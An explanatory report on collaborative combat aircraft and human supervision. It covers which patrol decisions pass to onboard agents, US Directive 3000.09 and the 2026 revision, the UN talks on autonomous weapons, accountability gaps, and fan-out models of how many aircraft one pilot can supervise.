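# Collaborative combat aircraft and human supervision: handing decisions to autonomous agents in a theatre of war

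## What collaborative combat aircraft are and which decisions they take

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that flies missions alongside crewed fighters. A human supervisor gives it a task, such as guarding a stretch of sky, and the agent, which is the software on board, works out how to do it. The supervisor watches what happens and can override the agent, and may be in a fighter, in another aircraft or at a ground station. *The Missing Pieces of NATO’s Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* (Anderson, 2025) describes the wider family to which CCAs belong as aircraft that execute human commands "without continuous operator control". Air Force Times reports that the US Air Force wants CCAs for strikes, reconnaissance and electronic warfare, and as decoys to draw fire away from crewed aircraft.

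Older machines do some of what a CCA does. A crew on the ground flies a remotely piloted drone such as the MQ-9 Reaper and works its sensors for the whole sortie. CCAs take what Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* calls "intent-based commands". The operator states what should happen and the agent does the flying, so one operator can manage several aircraft. An autopilot holds a heading or follows a preset route, even if a missile battery appears on that route. A missile steers itself, and some find their own target in the last part of the flight, but a missile can be used only once, and the person who fired it has little left to decide. A CCA takes new orders in the air and returns from its mission, so its supervisor keeps making decisions for as long as it flies.

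### The American programme

The US Air Force has ordered two types of aircraft for the first phase of its programme, the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril. The F stands for fighter and the Q for uncrewed, and the prototypes' designations also included a Y, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (2026). On 17 June 2026 the Air Force announced production contracts with both firms for a total of at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. The price is secret, but Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter purchases, put it at no more than a third of the cost of an F-35, or under roughly $30 million per aircraft, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

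The planned numbers then rise steeply. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) gives the current aim as at least 500 aircraft by 2032, and the Air Force eventually wants about 1,000. The larger figure dates from March 2023, when Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, announced two CCAs for each of 300 F-35s and 200 planned new fighters (Rosenberg, 2024, *AFA 2024*). Kendall called the number "somewhat arbitrary" in remarks quoted in Janes' *Aiming high*, and said that the ratio could rise above two per fighter if the technology allowed. The 1,000 therefore began as a planning assumption about how many aircraft go with each fighter, made without first measuring how many a pilot can manage. At two per pilot, 500 CCAs in the air at once would need 250 supervisors, most of whom would also be flying a fighter.

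Other countries are building similar aircraft. Boeing Australia is developing the MQ-28 Ghost Bat for the Royal Australian Air Force, which plans to have it operational in 2028. Türkiye has the Kızılelma, and Anderson lists further work in countries including Sweden, South Korea, Russia and China.

### Two layers of software

Two layers of software connect the supervisor's order to the aircraft's control surfaces. The lower layer, flight autonomy, keeps the aircraft flying and safe. The upper layer, mission autonomy, contains the agent and decides how to carry out the task. In the Department of the Air Force's briefing slides *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft's builder supplies the lower layer for "primary flight functions" and a separate software company supplies the upper layer for "tactical and mission level functions". An order to take off goes to the mission layer, which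 acts as the pilot and makes the flight layer perform the take-off, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* explains. An order to patrol takes the same path but leaves the agent far more to decide.

The US government owns the specification for the interface between the layers, called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). Every compliant aircraft has to accept instructions from every compliant agent, so the Air Force can replace one company's agent with another's on the same airframe, and can update an agent without reassessing whether the aircraft is safe to fly. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* quotes Helfrich as saying that the best algorithms could go onto any compliant aircraft "regardless of the vendor providing the algorithm". In February 2026, a prototype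 FQ-44 switched from Shield AI's agent, Hivemind, to a second agent during a single flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*.

Estimates of how long such a change takes differ. According to the project's own page, Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, swaps between aircraft can be made "in hours rather than months". Ben Bradley of Shield AI told Air & Space Forces Magazine that fitting Hivemind to a new type of aircraft takes weeks. Both may be right if the hours refer to aircraft on which engineers have already done that work.

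The Air Force buys the agents separately from the aircraft. Six companies may sell it licences over six years. Three of them (Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) are competing to become the main supplier for the first phase, and the Air Force is due to choose by summer 2027. TWZ's *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production* describes a contract under which the Air Force pays the full licence fee only if the software gives operators what they need, judged partly on their feedback.

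For a supervisor, though, two agents that fit the same software interface may be different to work with. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, noted that the competing agents differ and that some are better than others. If a pilot learns that one agent tends to break off an interception early, that lesson applies only to that agent, and the next update could make it false.

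### One patrol, decision by decision

Suppose that an F-22 pilot leads two FQ-44s on a patrol to keep hostile aircraft out of an area. This example uses the F-22 because the Air Force plans to start with that fighter. In *Air Force, Force Structure and Modernization Programs*, a written statement to the US Senate, Tabor, Cropsey and Niemi (2026) asked for money to give the F-22 a "quarterback" interface. "Quarterback" is the Air Force's word for the supervising pilot. At the hearing on 12 May 2026, Lieutenant General Christopher Niemi, the service's first chief modernization officer, said that the Air Force would initially use collaborative combat aircraft "sort of under the supervision of an F-22 pilot tethered" (quoted in IANS, *US warns robot fighters may surpass human pilots*).

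"Tethered" could mean a data link that has to stay connected, a distance the aircraft may not exceed, or a list of acts that need the pilot's approval. "Initially" suggests that this arrangement could change. Aerospace America reported that Niemi also told the senators a point would come when "a robot fighter is better than a manned fighter", though he gave no date and expected "some disappointments and nasty surprises" along the way. NDTV described aircraft that would start under human supervision and gradually take on more independent roles, but did not specify which decisions they would take over first.

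The table lists the decisions made on the patrol. It combines officials' statements with what tests have demonstrated, and the entries for formation, sensors, evasion and return are partly inference. The last column covers the most autonomous case in the range Anderson describes, an aircraft that receives only infrequent mission updates from a person.

| Decision | Who holds it now | Who would hold it later |
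|---|---|---|
| Route | The supervisor names an area or task; the agent plans the path | The agent, working from a general objective |
| Formation | The supervisor sets the position; the agent keeps it and avoids collisions | The agent, which may fly with no fighter nearby |
| Sensor use | The agent, within limits that people set | The agent |
| Evasion | The agent, within limits that people set | The agent |
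| Target selection | The supervisor picks the target | The agent, within rules that people wrote beforehand |
| Weapon release | The supervisor authorises the attack | The agent, if armed forces accept this |
| Return | The supervisor recalls the aircraft; the agent flies it home | The agent |

The patrol starts with an operator at the base, who orders the take-off and then passes supervision to the F-22 pilot. Passing supervision from one person or station to another is called a handover. The Australians plan MQ-28 missions the same way, with a launch operator handing the aircraft over to the crew of a fighter or radar plane. If the F-22 has to leave to refuel, another pilot must take over the two FQ-44s and needs to know their task, what they have detected and what the first pilot has already authorised. According to Trevithick and Altman, the American services want to pass control of their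 CCAs back and forth among themselves, so the next supervisor could be a naval aviator who has never spoken to the first.

Next the F-22 pilot tells the FQ-44s which area to defend. This is delegation, the passing of a decision from a person to an agent, and a single order delegates many decisions at once, including the path, the spacing, the speed and where to point the radar. NAVAIR (2026), the US Navy's aviation command, described a similar test in which a simulated F/A-18 acted as mission lead and assigned patrol locations to two real target drones running Hivemind. When two simulated enemy aircraft moved towards those locations, the agents worked out how to respond according to their task. Because the enemy aircraft were simulated, a poor response would have done no harm.

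When a contact appears, the pilot is supposed to choose the target. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations in Jensen's unit, listed several things to check in the first large exercise, including whether "the button I push to say ‘target’" works properly. But the agent can make part of the selection before the pilot pushes that button, because the pilot chooses from what is on the display. If the agent has sorted the radar returns and dropped one as a flock of birds, the pilot cannot pick it, and if the agent has marked another as the most urgent threat, the pilot will probably look there first.

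The public position is clearest on weapon release. According to Anderson's summary, most writers assume that the aircraft takes non-lethal decisions and a person authorises any attack. Particle News' *Air Force CCA Program Enters Weapons Testing as F-22–Drone Teaming Advances*, a second-hand digest, reports that the US Air Force has committed to this arrangement. When an MQ-28 first shot down a target drone, in December 2025, clearance to fire was one of only four main commands its operator gave.

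Decisions about evasion are harder to keep with a person, because a supervisor who had to approve each turn away from an incoming missile would have only seconds to answer over a data link. Leaving the decision to the agent is also difficult, because an aircraft that breaks away to save itself leaves its post and may open the gap it was there to close. The pilot or a commander can decide in advance how much risk the aircraft should accept, which may be a lot if it is meant partly as a decoy.

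Suppose finally that the pilot realises the contact is an airliner, cancels the interception and orders the FQ-44s away. This is a takeover, meaning that a person takes a decision, or the controls, back from the agent. It gives the pilot less control than a driver gets by taking the steering wheel back from a car's driving software. Mobility Engineering's *F-22 Pilot Controls Drone With Tablet* describes a trial in which the F-22 pilot had a cockpit interface for telling a drone which mission profile to execute. A pilot with that kind of interface can replace the agent's task, but software still flies the new one. If the data connection fails, which is called a lost link, the supervisor can't take anything back, and the aircraft acts on whatever instructions it already holds.

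The FQ-44s fly home, a ground operator takes back control, and they land. Fighter pilots then hold a debrief to go over who did what and why. Jensen wants to debrief the agent too, by questioning a large language model that would explain what the agent did at a given moment. That tool is still in development. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, gave the reason for wanting something like it when he said the Air Force has to field these aircraft in a way that allows "our human brain to stay wrapped around the decision space".

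### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military autonomy usually use three labels for the human role in a machine's decisions. With a person in the loop, the machine waits for approval before it acts. With a person on the loop, it acts unless the person stops it. With a person out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene.

Even specialists use these labels differently. Anderson uses "on the loop" for an arrangement in which a person authorises every attack. By the definitions above, that person is in the loop for attacks and on the loop for everything else. The F-22 pilot on the patrol would be in the loop for weapon release, on the loop for the route and out of the loop for a two-second evasive turn, all within a minute.

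Timing also makes the labels hard to apply. A pilot who expects jamming might authorise the FQ-44s to attack any aircraft that crosses a certain line in the next ten minutes. A person has then authorised the attack, but nobody has looked at the particular aircraft when the missile is fired, so either "in the loop" or "out of the loop" would be defensible. The labels also don't show what the person knows. A pilot who approves an attack two seconds after the agent recommends it, with nothing else to go on, counts as in the loop. A more informative description of each decision would state who makes it, when, on what information, and whether anyone can still undo it.

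Anderson thinks that humans will eventually leave the loop for attacks as well, and that NATO should prepare for this. He argues that software can respect legal and ethical limits because rules of engagement already contain things a program can check, such as safe zones on a map, lists of sensitive targets, safe distances and estimates of collateral damage. This is a fair reply to the objection that the limits cannot be put into numbers at all, but it is weaker for cases like the airliner, or a damaged fighter that may or may not still be attacking, where the hard part is telling what an aircraft is or what it is doing.

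Several kinds of evidence bear on whether a pilot can supervise a patrol like this one. Law and military policy, which draw their own line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, define what the supervisor must be able to do. Mathematical models estimate how many aircraft one person can handle and when stepping in is worthwhile. Controlled experiments measure workload, trust and how people take back control. The remaining evidence comes from agents that engineers trained in simulation and then flew in crewed jets, simulators that pilots and agents share, war games about who should command the aircraft, the flight tests of 2025 and 2026, and the combat record of older weapons that already fire without waiting for a person.

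## What law and military policy require of the human supervisor

The F-22 pilot on the patrol works under two sets of rules. The law of armed conflict binds anyone who plans or decides on an attack, whatever the weapon. American military policy adds rules for weapons that perform some functions autonomously, most of which are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (*DoDD 3000.09*, 2023). Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the department rewrote it in January 2023.

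### Directive 3000.09

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of how well an aircraft flies itself. The 2012 wording, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets "without further intervention by a human operator." The 2023 definition is almost the same. A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, though its software may find, track and rank candidates and choose when to fire. The directive also has a category for autonomous weapons whose operator can stop an attack, so a weapon with a person on the loop counts as autonomous however closely that person watches it.

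An FQ-44 built to carry only sensors falls outside the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09*, but arming the aircraft brings it under the directive. The 2012 version explicitly excluded unarmed uncrewed platforms, and the 2023 version excludes systems that are not weapon systems.

Both kinds of weapon must allow the people who command and operate them to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy rests on this phrase, but the directive does not define it. The Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 revision again left it unexplained, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity. American diplomats told the UN in 2018 that the flexibility was deliberate, because the right amount of judgement differs between weapons and situations. That is a reasonable defence of a rule that has to cover torpedoes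 as well as jets, but an F-22 pilot cannot tell from it whether a two-second glance at a display is enough. A commander can exercise the judgement in advance, by deciding to send a particular weapon to a particular place for a particular time, so the phrase does not require a person to approve each shot, although people often assume it does.

The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. Three officials must agree each time: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the Under Secretary responsible for research (before development) or for acquisition (before fielding). The 2023 rewrite added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through this process. Breaking Defense judged that it did so "while not actually imposing any major new limitations".

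Four kinds of weapon skip the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect crewed bases, ships and vehicles from sudden or massed attack
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles, an exemption that was new in 2023
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent, as SOFREP's *DoD on Killer AI Robots* notes. A legislative text, U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the Secretary of Defense to give notice of such waivers.

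The directive's testing and interface requirements apply to every weapon it covers, including those exempt from review. Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further input from the operator. Its interface must be understandable to a trained operator, show the state of the system and offer clear procedures for switching functions on and off. After a software change, developers must test again to confirm that the safety features still work. This retesting requirement is in tension with the promise of swapping agents "in hours rather than months". With the shared interface, engineers may not need to recheck that the aircraft is safe to fly, but a new agent that helps to choose targets counts as a different weapon for testing.

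These requirements show what the pilot should be given, but experiments and flight tests are needed to show whether a pilot with three contacts on the display and a fuel problem can use the interface. Outsiders also can't easily check how officials apply the directive, because the department has been "largely unforthcoming" about that and about specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

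### The revision ordered in 2026

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Secretary of Defense to update it within 90 days and then review it every year, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. The deadline fell in early September, but the new version was still unpublished late that month, according to a Washington Post report cited in Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*.

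Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could put American and allied troops at risk. He credited the 2023 procedures with keeping weapons inside geographical limits and ensuring that people can stop them, and he asked how the department would protect those safeguards if it sped up fielding or shortened testing. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants to broaden the definition of a weapon system to cover the whole chain from finding a target to striking it. That would suit CCAs, because an unarmed FQ-44 that finds and ranks targets for an armed one strongly influences what gets hit.

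In January Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* interprets this as a sign that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. In April the military approved new targeting doctrine that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to the Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That reply is compatible with the doctrine because it describes current practice, but how much it guarantees depends on which decisions count as critical.

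### Three cases on the patrol

In the simplest case, the F-22 pilot selects a hostile fighter on the display and an FQ-44 closes in and fires. The FQ-44 is then acting as a semi-autonomous weapon because a person chose the target, even if the agent chose when to launch. It is less certain whether the FQ-44 can skip the senior review. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* observes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". If the FQ-44's agent could select targets and only an order stops it, the exemption for weapons with no autonomous mode looks hard to claim. Eligibility then depends largely on whether engineers have removed the mode or only switched it off.

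Approving a group of targets is harder to classify. If the radar shows four hostile fighters in formation and the pilot approves all four, the pilot has selected a specific target group and the weapon is still semi-autonomous. But if the pilot orders an attack on any hostile fighter that crosses a line in the next ten minutes, the agent has to compare each new contact with that description, which is a large part of what "selecting" a target ordinarily means. The directive has no test for how specific a group must be, and a Just Security article questions whether the directive's categories work well for different kinds of target group. A sensible test would be whether the group existed, and the pilot could see it, at the moment of approval. By that test, the ten-minute order makes the FQ-44 an autonomous weapon, and three senior officials should have reviewed the aircraft before it flew the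 patrol.

In the last case, jamming cuts the link and the FQ-44 meets a fighter that nobody had selected as a target. The 2012 directive prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from selecting and attacking new targets when it loses communications. The definitions lead to the same result, since a weapon that attacked the fighter would be choosing its own target. The aircraft may continue an attack on a target the pilot had already selected, as long as the attack stays within the intended time and area. If it can't stay within those limits, it must stop, because it can't contact the pilot for further instructions.

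The department could still build an FQ-44 that attacks in these conditions, but it would have to submit the aircraft to senior review. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles would probably not help, because it covers supervised weapons, meaning ones that an operator can interrupt, and no operator can interrupt an aircraft without a link. An agent that shot at an attacker to save itself might therefore be within the exemption while the link was up, but not after it dropped.

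### Who makes the legal judgements

The law of armed conflict sets three main requirements for an attack. Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precautions are practical steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a weapon and a time that limit harm to them, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The fullest statement of these rules is in the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the Protocol but accepts the core of all three requirements as binding customary law.

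Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so the duty cannot pass to software. According to the US Department of Defense's summary, Directive 3000.09 similarly requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. A person therefore has to decide whether an agent's sorting of radar returns is good enough to act on.

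On the patrol, different people make these judgements at different times. When the F-22 pilot picks a single contact, the pilot relies on what the agent displays to judge whether it is a military aircraft. Under the ten-minute order, the pilot has to judge in advance that nothing civilian in that airspace will match the description before the time runs out. The commander who planned the patrol largely judges proportionality, knowing whether wreckage would fall on a town or into the sea. Cancelling an attack falls to whoever has a working link. If the commander expects to lose the link, nobody may be able to call off an attack on a misidentified airliner, so civilians have to be protected in advance by a smaller area, a shorter time or an order to hold fire.

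David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, thinks that software can take over part of this work, though he says human judgement can never be removed. NDTV's *Should Machines Decide Who Lives And Dies In A War?* reports his remarks about giving soldiers strict criteria, such as 95 per cent certainty about the target and no civilians present, and trusting them to carry out the attack. He argued that machines can follow such criteria as well as people can, and sometimes better. This is plausible for distinction, at least when the agent's stated certainty is accurate. But an agent that is right 95 per cent of the time misidentifies five in every hundred contacts, and someone has to decide whether that is tolerable over a busy air route or only over a battlefield. Proportionality is harder to turn into a threshold, because the value of shooting down one aircraft depends on what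 else is happening in the war.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed for more than a decade whether autonomous weapons need their own rules. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block any text.

In September 2026 an expert group met in Geneva to finish its report. According to a Washington Post account in Segye Ilbo, based on anonymous sources, American and Russian diplomats edited the text intensively for about the final 15 hours. By the end, the text no longer included a passage on predictable and reliable operation, a duty to weigh ethical considerations, or a requirement for a person to review targets chosen by AI before an attack. The Post noted that the existing American directive contains similar provisions. If the account is right, the United States was resisting an international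 commitment close to what it already asks of its own forces. The explanation from Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch is that Washington prefers voluntary guidelines to binding rules where it wants to keep a military lead.

At the convention's review conference in November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules, and about 100 countries supported such rules, according to the Reuters report in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning on the final night, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" because of Russia's objections, and the reference to prohibitions and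 restrictions had been removed. On 21 November the conference agreed to elaborate an instrument by consensus, with a target of 2028, and left its legal force undecided.

Accounts differ on who was to blame. Løvold of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, holds Russia and the United States jointly responsible. Diplomats quoted by the Guardian, and cited in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, said that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks while the American delegates looked for a compromise. According to the same report, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, and some states argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, defended the two-year mandate as a "concrete result", according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The conference did not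 change a CCA supervisor's duties under the general law of armed conflict, and no treaty on autonomous weapons adds to them.

### Should a person approve every attack?

Petraeus and Flanagan argue against waiting for human approval in *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn't ready for it*, a March 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs. They start with Ukraine, where machines increasingly carry out missions faster than people can follow and jamming cuts the links between operators and drones. They expect autonomous systems to form units the size of a platoon or even a battalion that coordinate without human intervention. According to the summary in Kurir's *Bivši šef CIA otkrio šta nas čeka 2030*, they conclude that a side that insists on human approval before every move will lose, because the time between finding a target and striking it becomes too short for human reflexes.

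But Kurir also reports their view that life-and-death decisions should remain essentially human, above all in democracies. The two positions are compatible if people make those decisions when they give the orders rather than at each shot. Hvylya's *Petraeus reveals the real autonomous warfare problem hiding behind the drone hype* quotes them calling autonomy a "command-design problem" that needs new doctrine and organisation. Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) goes further, predicting that after 2030 any military that keeps humans in the loop, or even on it, will lose.

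The opposing case is for meaningful human control, a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. People use it in different ways, but it usually means that someone understands the situation and the weapon well enough to make a real decision, has time to make it and can stop the attack. This control normally has to last into the attack, whereas the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" can be satisfied before take-off.

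The International Committee of the Red Cross argues for limits on autonomous weapons partly because their behaviour can be hard to predict. They can be "unpredictable", it said after the November conference, whereas a bullet follows a distinct path, in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A person who can't foresee what a weapon will hit can't judge whether the attack is lawful. Since 2021 the Red Cross has recommended banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. It would restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and the presence of civilians, and require that a person be able to intervene in time. A CCA that attacks only military jets over open sea would come close to meeting those restrictions, but it would no longer meet the requirement for human intervention once it lost its communications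 link.

The strength of the speed argument depends on the decision being delegated. If two aircraft 60 kilometres apart approach each other at a combined 600 metres per second, they meet in 100 seconds. That leaves time to approve one attack, though an early missile launch shortens it. With eight contacts, the pilot has an average of about 12 seconds for each while also flying a fighter. When a missile is incoming, there may be no time for approval at all. Speed is therefore a good reason to delegate evasion and some forms of defence, but a weaker reason to delegate every attack on a patrol.

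Jamming is the more serious problem for defenders of human approval, because a faster pilot or a better display doesn't help if the aircraft cannot receive the pilot's answer. An air force then has to choose between a CCA that holds its fire, and may lose the fight, and one that acts on approval given beforehand. Prior approval is a real human decision, but it becomes less sound as the situation departs from what the pilot expected. Restricting the approval to a short time and a small area limits that departure, but also makes the aircraft less useful.

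Supporters of human control also doubt that approval protects anyone when it is given too quickly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that time pressure and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, turn supervision into "rubber-stamping". The Cipher Brief's essay on Ukraine, *Human vs. Machine*, describes the same risk when there are more targets than any operator can review. American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 even with people in the loop, and CNAS (2026) links this to operators who did not understand how the system worked.

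Both camps agree that people are slow, but they draw opposite conclusions. Petraeus and Flanagan would redesign command so that the machines need not wait for people. Advocates of human control would restrict the machines so that a person can keep up. Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare* that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making". The worst arrangement, which neither camp defends, would be to require a pilot's approval but leave the pilot no time to think about it, because this would cause delay without adding human judgement.

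### The responsibility gap

In *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) ask how armed forces can adopt AI and still preserve legal accountability. Some philosophers argue that beyond a certain point they can't. Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of this argument in 2007, and it would apply if an FQ-44 shot down an airliner that its agent took for a bomber. The programmers could say that they had warned the buyer about unpredictable behaviour, and the commander could say that nobody could have foreseen or controlled this particular choice. Blaming the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer a punishment. Sparrow concluded that it is wrong to use a weapon in war if nobody can fairly be blamed for the deaths it causes.

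Command responsibility is the usual answer to who is liable when an autonomous agent acts unlawfully, but taken literally, the doctrine does not quite apply. It makes a commander criminally liable for the crimes of subordinates if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. It seems to suit autonomous agents because it was made for cases in which the commander did not fire the weapon. However, it requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and an agent is not a person and forms no criminal intent.

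A better version of the reply considers the commander's own conduct instead of a subordinate's. A commander who sends an armed aircraft into a busy air route, knowing that its agent confuses airliners with bombers, has made a reckless decision, and so has an official who waived the tests that would have revealed the fault. Some war-crimes courts have accepted recklessness as enough for guilt. This defeats the claim that nobody can be to blame, but it does not cover the case in which everyone took reasonable care and the agent still failed in a way that no test had revealed. The law has a similar gap for human error, since a careful pilot who makes an honest mistake is not a war criminal, although the state may owe compensation if the attack broke the law. Agents could make such cases more common and the blame harder to trace.

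Handovers make it even harder to assign responsibility. For example, one pilot might approve a group of targets, leave to refuel and pass the FQ-44s to a second pilot, who is supervising when the agent fires at the airliner. The first pilot decided on the attack without seeing the airliner, and the second could have stopped it but may not have known that the approval was still in force. An investigator would need a record of what each pilot had approved, what the display showed and when authority passed. Without that record, Sparrow's gap could arise for a more ordinary reason than the one he gave, because nobody could establish which person was at fault.

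## Models of how much one person can supervise and when to intervene

The second pilot could have saved the airliner only by noticing the problem and acting in time. Whether that was possible depends on how much attention two FQ-44s require, how well a pilot can tell a faulty manoeuvre from one that only looks odd, and how long a takeover lasts. Researchers have modelled these factors since the early 2000s, at first mostly for ground robots and later for drones. All F-22 and FQ-44 figures in the worked examples below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

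### Fan-out

One person can fly about one drone by direct control. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, notes that American civil rules require a waiver to control more than one small drone at a time. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported that military drones needed at least one operator each. In its later CODE programme trials, one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, sometimes without communications or GPS.

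Fan-out is the number of autonomous vehicles that one person can supervise effectively. It depends on two durations. Neglect time is how long a vehicle keeps performing acceptably after the supervisor turns to something else, and interaction time is how long the supervisor then needs to put it right. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, divide interaction time by the sum of the two to get the share of a person's attention that one robot takes. Fan-out is the inverse of that share:

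fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose an FQ-44 can patrol for 100 seconds unattended and then needs 20 seconds of attention. During those 100 seconds the supervisor can deal with five other aircraft, and adding the original one gives a fan-out of 6. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain the "plus one" this way in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*.

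With six aircraft, though, the supervisor would be busy every second. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. With that limit, the supervisor in the example could handle four aircraft.

Neglect time also depends on what the commander will accept. If the commander tolerates a 10-kilometre gap in the patrol line instead of a 2-kilometre one, the pilot can look away for longer, which raises fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich note that a designer can lengthen neglect time just by slowing a robot down. They expect neglect time to shrink as the task becomes more complex, so a figure measured on a quiet patrol would overstate what the pilot can manage once enemy fighters arrive.

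Cummings and Mitchell correct the formula for the time that a vehicle spends waiting for help:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A vehicle waits when the supervisor is busy with another one or hasn't noticed a problem. If an FQ-44 waits 20 seconds on average, fan-out falls from 6 to 3.5 (100 ÷ 40 + 1). Cummings and Mitchell regard such a figure as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles someone will manage.

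They tried the correction on twelve people, most with military or piloting experience, who each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Including waiting time lowered estimated capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much the software helped. Problems the supervisors hadn't noticed accounted for 63 per cent of waiting time in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds, and estimated capacity still fell by 36 per cent. Another version warned of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but the results give reason to doubt that more automation or advice will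 by itself keep a supervisor aware of what is happening.

The F-22 pilot must also fly and fight. If that leaves 30 per cent of the pilot's attention free, and each FQ-44 needs 20 seconds of attention in every 120, the pilot can supervise 0.3 × 120 ÷ 20 = 1.8 aircraft, which in practice means one. Kendall's planning figure was two per fighter. Shortening the interaction from 20 seconds to 17 would raise the number to just over two, so a modest improvement to the cockpit display could decide whether the planned ratio works. Also counting the 20 seconds of waiting would lower the result to about one.

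### When several aircraft need help at once

These formulas assume that the vehicles are identical and work independently, and that the supervisor deals with them one at a time. They also use average times, which can make a workload look manageable when it is not. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots, estimates that one operator supervising ten laboratory robots would be busy between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task. It warns that these averages put no limit on the number of simultaneous alerts or on how long a robot might wait.

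Alerts on a patrol will tend to come together, because the same enemy threatens every aircraft. If six FQ-44s all need help at the same moment and each takes 20 seconds, the supervisor reaches the last one after 100 seconds. The average wait is 50 seconds, which reduces fan-out to about 2.4. Even two FQ-44s are awkward for the F-22 pilot to supervise. A pilot who can spare only 30 per cent of their attention needs about 67 seconds to do 20 seconds of work, during which two aircraft closing at 600 metres per second get 40 kilometres closer. The pilot could help one FQ-44 sooner by dropping everything else, but then nobody would be attending to the F-22's own fight.

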